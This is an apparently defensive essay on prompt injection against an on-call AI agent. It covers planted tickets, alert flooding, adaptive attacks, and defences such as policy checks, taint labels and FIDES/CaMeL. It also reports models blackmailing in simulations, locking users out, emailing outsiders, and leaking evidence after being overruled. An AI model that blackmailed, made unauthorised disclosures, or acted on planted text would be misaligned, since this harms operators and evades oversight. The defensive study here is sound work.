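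That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, but the baseline probably exaggerates what it would achieve in a real company. Most companies already have somebody the agent could write to, but Anthropic had deliberately removed the agent's other options. The e-mails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. Anthropic also found that models generally preferred ethical options when they had any, so restoring one was likely to help.

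The blackmail rate comes from a text simulation, in which a model responds to a description of an escalation channel. The description might promise, for example, that a complaint will halt the replacement until an independent person has reviewed it. Only something outside the model can enforce that, such as software that refuses to shut the agent down while a complaint is open. The blackmail rate would be the same if nobody had built the software, so it is evidence about steering a model and shouldn't be counted as evidence for enforcement.

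The 0.85% figure does not measure resistance to injection, because Wiser Human's account describes no test in which an outsider planted text to misuse the escalation route. An agent that escalates readily could even be easier to exploit for false alarms, since an attacker only has to give it a reason for concern. Wiser Human worries that, even without an attacker, an agent might escalate selectively over longer tasks, reporting people who could later restrict its autonomy and keeping quiet about others.

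### Reports to outsiders that nobody requested

Some models have contacted people other than those they were supposed to contact. In 2025, VentureBeat quoted the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. In test scenarios where users were committing serious wrongdoing, and the model had a command line and a system prompt that encouraged initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk e-mails to journalists and the police. Earlier models had done this too, but less readily.

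*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer case in its account of models that coached whistleblowers, among other failures. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) gives the details. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant called Atlas in a fictional version of Anthropic's safety team, with instructions to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of an unreleased model and e-mailed the chief executive. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead.

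Atlas told him that the decision was his to make. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it. Within the story, Atlas had a real reason to raise the alarm and described the evidence to the right person first. Its failure was turning to the wrong recipients when it disagreed with the answer it got.

People disagree about how much such a scenario shows. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up these scenarios to produce a particular outcome. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) accepts that behaviour in adversarial tests needn't carry over to deployment. It still recommends that government agencies prepare for such behaviour, and classifies covert whistleblowing by a model as a possible unauthorised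 disclosure. Under its definition, an insider can do harm while believing that he is right. That seems the correct standard for an operator too, because a company may be glad that an agent has strong ethical concerns but can't run an alerting channel without knowing who will receive its data.

Unwanted messages to outsiders also occur outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that this and the other cases in the report had minimal real-world impact. The form may not have been meant to raise an alarm, but like an unwanted alarm, it sent information to an outside party that the operator didn't want the agent to contact.

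An attacker might be able to exploit the same tendency. In the Atlas scenario, researchers wrote the documents that convinced the model of a cover-up, and an outsider could do the same. A customer might plant convincing evidence that the payment company was stealing from its users, in the hope that an on-call agent with an e-mail tool would send it to a regulator or a newspaper. This is an inference from two separate findings, that models act on planted text and that they sometimes report wrongdoing unprompted.

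Better scores on injection tests wouldn't necessarily rule out escalations based on false accusations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card, but also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A test of whether a model obeys planted instructions may miss a false accusation, which can lead the model to alert someone even though it contains no instruction to do so.

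### Flooding the engineer with false alerts

An attacker can hide true alerts among false ones, even if every true alert is accurate and goes to the right person. Suppose the payment company's agent sends 20 true alerts in a day and the engineer has time to read 50, so he reads them all. Then planted tickets cause 180 false alerts. If he can't tell the two kinds apart and picks 50 of the 200 at random, each alert has a 25% chance of being read. On average, he reads 5 of the true alerts and misses 15.

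More generally, when there are more alerts than the engineer can read, the expected number of true alerts he reads is T × C / (T + F), where T is the number of true alerts, F is the number of false ones and C is the number he has time to read. The attacker gets most of the benefit early, because the first 180 false alerts cut the chance that the engineer reads a given true alert from 100% to 25%, and another 300 would cut it only to 10%. After the first 180, a customer who cares only about the alert on his refunds has a 75% chance that nobody reads it.

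A large company may be close to the limit before anyone attacks it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* gives an illustrative calculation in which an account records a million events a day and a detector flags one in 10,000. That produces about 100 alerts a day, twice what the engineer in this example can read.

How many true alerts an engineer reads depends heavily on how he chooses them, and real engineers don't choose at random. If he reads the most severe alerts first, and the planted text has marked all the false ones as critical, he will spend the whole day on false alerts. If the attacker can't influence severity, and the true alerts rank higher, he will read all 20. Software that combines repeated alerts also helps. If the 180 false alerts all describe the same imaginary failure, it will reduce them to one item, leaving 21 to read. To avoid this, the attacker would have to invent many different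 failures, and the tickets needed to do so might attract attention.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer keeps reading 50 alerts however many are false. When nine in ten are false, he may give up sooner. If he stops after 20, he will read only two true alerts on average. Engineers call this loss of attention alert fatigue, and it could continue after the false alerts stop, because he has learned to ignore the agent. Nobody responded to the agents' output in Hu and colleagues' study, so the results can't show how quickly alert fatigue would set in. The same problem affects approval requests, but a tired engineer may press Approve to make them stop instead of ignoring them.

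## Why a rule written in the prompt is not a guarantee

Even if the payment company's system prompt tells the agent to page only people on tonight's rota, a planted ticket can still lead it to page someone else. The model uses both the rule and the ticket to compute a probability for each possible next token. The rule makes the wrong name less likely to appear in the call to page(), but not impossible, and if the model writes that name, the harness will run the call.

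Rules in prompts still help. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, for example, tags and a warning made false claims of authority much less likely to succeed. But a lower success rate gives less protection when the attacker can try many times.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

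1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 2.3% chance of success, an attacker has about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 90% chance in 100. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the defense can fail on only about one attempt in 10,000. Demonstrating a failure rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test attacks without a single failure.

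The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the customer sends the same ticket 100 times and the model treats it the same way each time, the copies achieve no more than the first one did. Success rates can also differ between tasks. Suppose the average of 2.3% comes from two equal groups of tasks, one where attacks never work and one where they work 4.6% of the time. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of the second group and none of the first, or about 50% of all tasks instead of the 90% the formula gives.

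Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%, so assuming independence overstates the danger, especially for 100 attempts. But an operator who saw only the 4.7% figure would have had little idea that a persistent attacker could succeed more often than not.

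An attacker who learns from his failures can do better than the formula predicts, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. David C expects attackers to need this kind of practice, and recommends logging failed tool calls so that defenders can detect it. That advice works better with a rota check than with a rule in the prompt, because the check leaves a record that somebody can investigate when it refuses a page. When the model ignores a planted ticket, no call fails, so the attacker can try again unnoticed.

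### A rule against running commands

In April 2026, Shah's *LogJack* tested a rule written in the prompt. The benchmark has 42 logs and error reports stored on AWS, of which 32 contain a planted command and ten are harmless. Eight models investigated each item five times under each of two prompts, giving 160 attack trials per model and prompt. The basic prompt told the agent that it could investigate and fix problems. The second added an instruction to report its findings and not execute any fixes. The test harness intercepted every command, so nothing dangerous ran.

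An attack counted as a success if the first dangerous command the model issued matched the planted one exactly. Shah also counted every dangerous command, such as a change to access rights, whether or not it had been planted.

| Model | Ran the planted command | The same, with "do not execute" | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
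| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last two columns show results for the basic prompt. The added instruction worked very well for most models. GPT-4o went from running more than half of the planted commands to running none, and only Llama 3.3 70B still ran them often.

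However, this rule was unusually easy to follow because it banned a whole kind of action, so the model never had to decide whether a particular command was legitimate. An operator who wants an agent that fixes nothing can withhold the tools that change things, as Shah also recommends, and then even Llama 3.3 70B couldn't run a planted command. The payment company can't do the same for warnings, because its agent has to page somebody on some nights, and a rule about when to page leaves the model to judge whether a ticket is true. *LogJack* also scored only commands. Models that obeyed the added instruction still wrote reports after reading the planted text, and the results don't show whether those reports were accurate.

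Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, even without the instruction. But zero successes in 160 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, which would give an attacker a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The true rate may be far lower. However, the 2.3% limit assumes that the trials are independent, and they were five repeats of each of 32 texts. If each text counts only once, the limit rises to about 11%.

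Sonnet 4.6 did run other dangerous commands in 31 of the 160 trials, as its own attempts to investigate or repair the supposed problem. It ran none in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably prompted them. The model flagged an injection in 115 of the 160 trials, but suspicion did not always prevent it from running dangerous commands. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on the attacks, so the planted text may have had little to do with them.

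In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a planted command suspicious and removed the web address where the command would have sent data, but still ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. An agent paging an engineer could fail in a similar way if it dropped the least believable part of a ticket and repeated the rest.

A third prompt told the models to execute any fix they identified. Six of the planted texts were designed to make the agent run the attacker's program, and each was tried five times, for 30 trials per model. The new prompt raised the number of trials in which GPT-4o ran the program from 22 to 28, but lowered the number for Llama 3.3 70B from 29 to 19. Few operators would have predicted that urging a model to act would make it less likely to run an attacker's program, so an operator who rewords a prompt or moves it to a new model has to measure its effect again.

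### The same policy as text and as code

*LogJack* shows what a rule in the prompt can do, but does not test enforcement by software. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, May 2026) compares the two. Under its policy, a document or web page may inform an agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with outside effects. One version puts the policy at the start of the prompt and asks the model to report its decisions, without acting on them. In the other, software checks each tool call before it runs and can allow it, ask the user or block it.

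They tested both versions with GPT-5.4-mini on 100 malicious and 50 legitimate tasks in areas such as finance, law and file management. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a defence, 17% with the policy in the prompt and 4% with the software. With 100 attacks, the fall from 22% to 17% could easily be due to chance, but the further fall to 4% is unlikely to be. Half of the malicious tasks came directly from the user instead of from planted material, so the figures don't measure indirect prompt injection alone.

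With the extra protection from the software, the agent completed only 75% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 86% both without a defence and with the policy in the prompt. A difference of 11 percentage points on 50 tasks could be chance, but the completion rates of the other three models in the study also fell by 12 to 18 points with the software, so the loss is probably real.

A user notices and complains when a guard wrongly blocks a file edit, but an engineer whose page is wrongly blocked stays asleep during an outage. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that systems refuse to act when they can't establish where an instruction came from. That is sensible for most tools, but for a pager it would let an attacker suppress a warning just by making the evidence look suspect.

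Moving a decision outside the model doesn't make it reliable either. AIRGuard's decision depends partly on an estimate of how risky an action is, and that estimate can be wrong. Qin and colleagues traced the attacks that still succeeded on a second benchmark, which hides attacks in add-on skills and helper files. Eight of 91 attacks got past the guard with one GPT model and nine with another. In 11 of those 17 cases, the guard failed to identify the decisive action as dangerous. On the same benchmark with GPT-5.4-mini, 22.0% of attacks succeeded against an older guard called ARGUS, compared with 13.2% when there was no defence. A rota check can give a guarantee that AIRGuard can't, because it compares a name with a list and needs no estimate of risk.

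### Attackers who adapt

Most tests of injection defences, including *LogJack*, use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in this way. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have good reason to want such defences to work. The automated attacks generated a text, measured how close it came to succeeding and used the result to write the next one. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in an online competition.

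Two of the defences are forms of prompting. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text with special delimiters so that the model can tell what to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the task, which Hu and colleagues also tried. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The competitors found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One of the attacks on sandwiching made the attacker's step look like a requirement of the user's own task. Repeating the task doesn't expose this trick, because the model already treats the step as part of what the user wants.

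Filters that screen text for injections have much the same weakness. In *LogJack*, filters from Microsoft and an open-source project each caught one of the 32 planted texts, and Google's caught none. They detected the same texts when Shah removed the log formatting around them. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, including Google's, and their adaptive attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But such a filter is another model that classifies text, so running it as separate software doesn't guarantee that it will catch an injection.

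The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the results of each attempt, including the filters' confidence scores. The payment company's customer lacks these advantages and sees very little of what the agent does with his ticket. He could partly make up for this by practising on his own copy of a commercial agent, if he can find out which one the company uses. Human competitors also succeeded with limited information about their targets. On a selected set of cases, they collectively broke every defence, while the automated search broke 69%. But that result took hundreds of people working on the same targets, so we can infer little from it about how long a single customer would need.

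Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but can never prove it is sound. If a company tries 50 known attacks on its agent and they all fail, it knows that the agent resists those 50, but not how the agent would handle a text written to get around the agent's particular prompt.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also try to make the model itself harder to mislead. The main approach, which Wallace and colleagues set out in 2024, ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above the output of tools. Developers train a model on cases where two sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists several later methods, such as marking each token inside the model with the kind of source it came from and training models to ignore instructions embedded in data. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a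 dataset for training frontier models to respect the ranking.

The results have been uneven. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the ranking as "proven brittle" in recent tests, because a model can give a lower-ranked request more weight than the system prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested a model trained with MetaSecAlign, a method whose developers had reported that attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues blame training on a fixed collection of attacks. Image-recognition researchers met the same problem earlier, and what worked was generating new attacks against the model throughout its training.

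OpenAI now similarly trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its models, and trains the models to resist what GPT-Red finds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this helped raise the share of indirect injections that its models resist from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. When users tried to override higher-ranked instructions directly, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

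Anthropic's results are about as good. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports results on a benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, they succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 controlled a web browser. Anthropic says the newer Opus 5.5 does about as well or better.

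These figures are a serious reason to rely on the model. An attacker who sends a few ordinary injections to Opus 5 or Astra will nearly always fail, and OpenAI says its model's training already stops most of the attempts it knows of to steal data through ChatGPT. A model that recognizes a planted ticket also avoids sending false pages or wrongly staying silent, errors that the rota check can't prevent. If the payment company had to choose between Opus 5 without a rota check and GPT-4o with one, I think Opus 5 would probably be the better choice.

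The company doesn't have to choose, and it has good reasons to keep the check. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that an attacker would probably do worse than this. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 3% within 15 attempts, while the measured rate was 2.0%. But even a much smaller chance is worth removing when the check only has to compare against a list.

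The new figures also depend on who attacked the model. Astra's 99.79% comes from OpenAI's own tests, which use the same automated attack method that OpenAI used in training the model. Nasr and colleagues caution that even the more successful kind of training protects only against the range of attacks it covered. A person who writes a ticket in a style GPT-Red never tried might succeed more than 0.21% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the earlier percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a real breach, and the same is true of the new ones.

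A model's resistance can also vary greatly from one setting to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, at least one of 200 still succeeded 57.1% of the time. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded only 0.5% of the time. But in Anthropic's browser tests, according to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked it about 31% of the time before safeguards were applied. Opus 5's clean record in 129 browser scenarios is a real advance, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.8%, and we can't infer from it how the model would handle support tickets and pager alerts.

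My main concern is that these tests may define attacks too narrowly. OpenAI's indirect tests, for instance, use malicious instructions that try to redirect the agent beyond what the user asked. A false but believable explanation for last night's errors isn't such an instruction. In *LogJack*, Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score on planted commands but still ran dangerous commands of its own. A model could likewise score close to 100% on an injection benchmark and still mark a real attack as minor because it believed a customer's lie.

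David C doubts that training, detection or the marking of data can fully repair a model. He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker might get direct access to whatever tools the model can call, and to reconsider using a language model if they couldn't tolerate that. If the payment company relies only on a rule in the prompt, a customer could, at worst, page anybody at any hour with any message. A rota check would limit that customer to sending false messages to the engineer on call that night, which is still bad, but a company could survive it.

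### Approvals that nobody gave

A prompt-level rule can also fail when nobody is attacking. An agent that works all night may collect more text than the model can read at once. Many harnesses handle this by having the model summarize the history, then discarding most of it and letting the agent continue from the summary. If the summary misstates what the agent is allowed to do, the agent later reads the error as part of its own notes, and often no person has seen it.

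In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how often models' summaries misstate what an agent is allowed to do. Small open models worked on made-up office and coding tasks, while software kept a separate record of which actions were allowed. On fresh tasks, one of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B included an approval that didn't exist, as did 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b. Nonexistent restrictions were more common, appearing in 1.2% and 2.4% of cases, respectively. They may lead the agent to ask for approval it doesn't need, which adds to the requests a tired engineer has to read.

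Most of the false approvals arose in one of two ways. In some cases, the summary included an approval but left out its later withdrawal. In others, a person without authority had said that an action needed no approval, and the summary recorded this as permission. Nobody in the study was trying to deceive the agent, but a customer who can write tickets can make the same kind of remark. If the agent's summary turned that remark into an approval, a model trained to distrust tool output might trust it because it would no longer look like a stranger's text, although Chu didn't test this.

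To see whether the false approvals mattered, Chu restarted agents from the moment of the summary, either with the false sentence or with neutral filler in its place. Agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the false sentence and in 7 with the filler. Agents that kept their full history took none. Chu chose to combine these runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. Two copies of one Claude model identified the false sentences, and their judgements agreed only moderately with a human reader's. In small exploratory tests with larger models, the false approvals led to no unauthorised actions, so the problem may be less serious for the models that companies use.

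Better wording made invented restrictions less common. Chu replaced the system prompt's original sentence, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining that approval was necessary only where the rules or the user's request said so. The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on tasks not used to develop the change. The agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. A change like this takes an operator a minute and is worth making.

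Correct wording was much less effective against a false approval already in the summary. In another test, Chu deliberately planted a false approval, and the agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Replacing the false sentence with filler reduced the number to one. Leaving it in place and adding a correct statement of what the agent was allowed to do reduced the number only to 42. Software that checked its own record for the approval before running the action would have stopped the action in every one of those runs.

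## Permissions and policy checks on the alerting tool

The payment company can put a program between the agent and the pager to run a policy check, which is a test that trusted code applies to each tool call before the call takes effect. The check can determine who receives a page and at what urgency, but it can do much less to ensure that the page is true.

### From a proposed call to a page

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a customer's ticket persuades the model that a run of failed payments is harmless test traffic. The model outputs a call to page() that names a database engineer on holiday as the recipient and sets a low severity. At this point the call is only text. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, recommend treating such output as a proposal and not as a command. The harness hands the proposal to trusted code, which works through four questions:

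1. Who is calling? The code identifies the agent by a credential that the harness presents, never by anything in the model's text.
2. May this agent use this tool?
3. Are the arguments acceptable? A severity has to be one of the permitted levels, for example, and a recipient has to be on the rota.
4. Where did the data behind the call come from, and could an outsider have written it?

The code then allows the call, rewrites it or refuses it, and records the decision with a reason. Here it should rewrite the call to alert tonight's payments engineer instead of the one on holiday, because if it refused the call, nobody would be alerted.

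The code has to run these checks at every call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that permission should be decided at the moment of the tool call, because a permission granted when the agent starts covers actions that nobody had in mind. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses an agent to sort customers' support tickets and checks the agent's access only at start-up. An attacker then compromises a scheduling add-on, and the agent goes on using the old permission to reach sensitive account functions.

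Security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote that guidance, which NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates to 1 May. The guidance recommends a central point that decides on each request as it arrives. For the pager, this means checking the rota at each call, in case engineers have swapped shifts.

### The confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate describes how an agent can become a confused deputy, misusing its privileges for somebody who lacks them. In its example, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on a company's machines. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that the user could not have deleted directly.

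Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs, would have prevented this. Installing patches doesn't require deleting logs, and the guidance says to keep agents where they have no write access to logs. For the on-call agent, least privilege rules out general-purpose e-mail and the tools that change an incident's status or override the on-call schedule.

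Default deny applies this principle by having trusted code refuse every tool that the operator hasn't listed, so a new tool stays unavailable until the operator approves it. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, staff from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, say that "the model is never the control" and call default deny at the tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents.

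They also warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. The on-call agent needs the first two. Restricting its pager to the company's own engineers removes most of its ability to communicate externally, and so most of the risk that a planted ticket gets it to send customer data to someone outside the company.

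Least privilege isn't enough, however, because the agent still needs access to page(). Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, and they hold that a valid credential doesn't establish that a particular action is authorised. The company therefore has to restrict what each call to page() can do.

### A policy for page()

The following policy prevents the model from choosing who receives an alert. The model supplies only a severity, a short summary and the reference numbers of the log entries or tickets it relied on.

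```
allowed tools: search_logs, read_ticket, page     (refuse all others)

on page(severity, summary, record_ids) from caller:
1  if caller is not the on-call agent: refuse
2  recipient = rota.on_call("payments", time_now)
3  severity  = higher of (severity, floor_from_rules(time_now))
4  quotes    = for each id: labelled quotation of records.fetch(id)
5  message   = rule_findings + "Agent's account:" + summary + quotes
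6  gateway.send(recipient, severity, message)
```

In line 3, ordinary rules set a minimum severity using numbers that the company's servers write, such as the share of card payments that failed in the last ten minutes. In line 4, trusted code fetches each record itself and quotes it with a label naming its source, such as "written by a customer". The model can't alter the quotation or remove the label. If the severity is invalid, the code uses the minimum, and if a record doesn't exist, it leaves out the quotation. It sends the page in either case. The gateway in line 6 is a separate service that holds the pager's credential.

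| Line | Property it helps to secure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Caller | Alerts are few enough to read, since no other program can page through this route | The agent itself can still page too often |
| 2. Recipient | The alert reaches the right person | The rota may be wrong |
| 3. Severity floor | The alert arrives in time, and its severity isn't too low for the facts | The model can still exaggerate |
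| 4. Quotations | The message describes the facts, in that the engineer can see which words came from outside | The quoted words may be false, and the model chooses what to quote |
| 5. Message | The message describes the facts, because it opens with what the rules found | The agent's account below may be wrong |
| 6. Gateway | None by itself, but it makes lines 1 to 5 unavoidable | Another route to the same phone |

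Under this policy the 2 a.m. attack mostly fails. If the rules require at least high severity when more than 5% of card payments fail, and 12% have failed, the right engineer gets a high-severity phone call. The message gives the 12% figure first, followed by the false story about test traffic, labelled as the agent's account. The engineer may still believe the story, but he is awake and can see the true failure rate.

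The gateway matters because it keeps the agent from bypassing the policy check. AWS explains that an agent can obtain temporary credentials with narrower permissions for each tool. This is useful, but an agent with even a narrow credential for the pager can call it without going through the policy check. With a gateway, the agent never has the credential. The company must also make sure that no other tool, such as a shell that can reach the paging service, lets the agent bypass the gateway.

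The policy doesn't limit how many pages the agent sends, and a crude limit could discard the only real alert that night. The policy also assumes a single team. In a company with many teams, the code should choose the rota based on which machine produced the errors. If the model chose the team, an attacker could again use a planted ticket to control who is paged.

### Labels that follow the data

The fourth question, where the data came from, needs more machinery than a rota. A program can attach a taint label to each piece of data as a tool reads it, recording whether an attacker could have written it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the method for AI agents. In the simplest scheme a label is either T, for trusted, or U, for untrusted, and an output takes the least trusted label among its inputs:

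T + T = T, T + U = U, U + U = U

An error count from the payment server has the label T, and a customer's ticket has the label U. A summary that the model writes after reading both has the label U, even if it mentions only the error count, because nobody can prove that the ticket didn't influence the wording. A more detailed scheme replaces T and U with a list of everyone who could have written the data. The summary's label is then the union of its sources' lists, so the page could show which customer's text may have influenced it.

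A language model mixes everything in its context, so the rule quickly spreads the untrusted label. If an on-call agent opens one ticket at 10 p.m., all its output for the rest of the night is labeled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Once every piece of data carries every label, the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. Researchers have tried to narrow the labels by working out which inputs influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone, but tracking labels precisely through a language model remains an unsolved problem.

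### FIDES, CaMeL and Progent

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which avoids label explosion by hiding untrusted text from the main model. When a tool returns a ticket, FIDES stores the untrusted body in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text. If it needs information from the text, it can ask a second, quarantined model that has no tools. Before any consequential call, a policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the operator's rules.

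For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted labels on both the decision to call it and the recipient, while allowing the message itself to be untrusted. This solves half of the problem with alerts. An engineer can still receive the log line that proves an intrusion, which a rule blocking all untrusted data would withhold, and no outsider can choose the recipient.

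CaMeL separates the work in a similar way, but it plans first. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan using only the user's trusted request, and a quarantined model without tools handles the untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call. If an attacker plants a new recipient in a document, the interpreter won't send anything to that recipient when the policy forbids it.

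*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. If a sandbox permits e-mail at all, planted text can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible e-mail, while CaMeL can block that one message because of where its contents came from. The same paper criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a subset of Python, a general-purpose language with features that make programs hard to analyse, and proposes a language designed for security.

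Progent, another research system, checks each tool call against an operator's rules about tools and their arguments. It is therefore the system most similar to the page() policy, which is a set of rules on one tool's arguments.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The original version, introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), has 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Costa and colleagues used a version with 36 attacker goals to compare FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything directly. They ran both on GPT-4o, with and without policy checks.

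| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates come from runs without an attack. Rates under attack are harder to interpret, because some of AgentDojo's planted texts overwrite information that the task needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to pay a bill after the attack has replaced the bill's contents, which makes the task impossible under any defence.

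The checks stopped every attack that the researchers counted, with either agent. Hiding untrusted text therefore wasn't necessary for security, but it helped the agent complete more tasks. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed about 50% of tasks and the basic agent with checks about 42%. Costa and colleagues emphasise this gain of eight points, but an operator who has no checks today would instead notice the fall from about 84% to 50%. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

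The perfect security score needs a qualification that matters for alerts. The researchers chose which fields to label untrusted by looking at where AgentDojo's attacks appear. This tests the enforcement cleanly, but it assumes the operator has already found every field an outsider can write to. A real company has to find those fields itself, and planted text in any field it misses will be labeled trusted.

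FIDES's score of zero with checks also depends on what the researchers counted as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring gave it three, all in Slack, and the researchers reclassified all three after inspecting them. Across the agents they tested, the cases they discounted included Slack messages that the policy permitted because they contained no links and leaked nothing, and attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's course of action. Discounting these is fair in a study of hijacking and data theft. In an alerting channel, though, an unwanted message to a colleague is a false alarm and a changed text is a misleading alert, and the score of zero is little evidence that FIDES prevents either.

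*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks on AgentDojo's tasks and tests five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a group of results that includes CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, attacks succeeded between 0% and about 6% of the time, and agents completed between 26% and 67% of tasks when nobody attacked. The generated attacks did not succeed more often than that. By contrast, the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat prompt-based defences. All five models are small or inexpensive, so a current flagship model may complete more tasks.

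### When tainted data decides whether to warn

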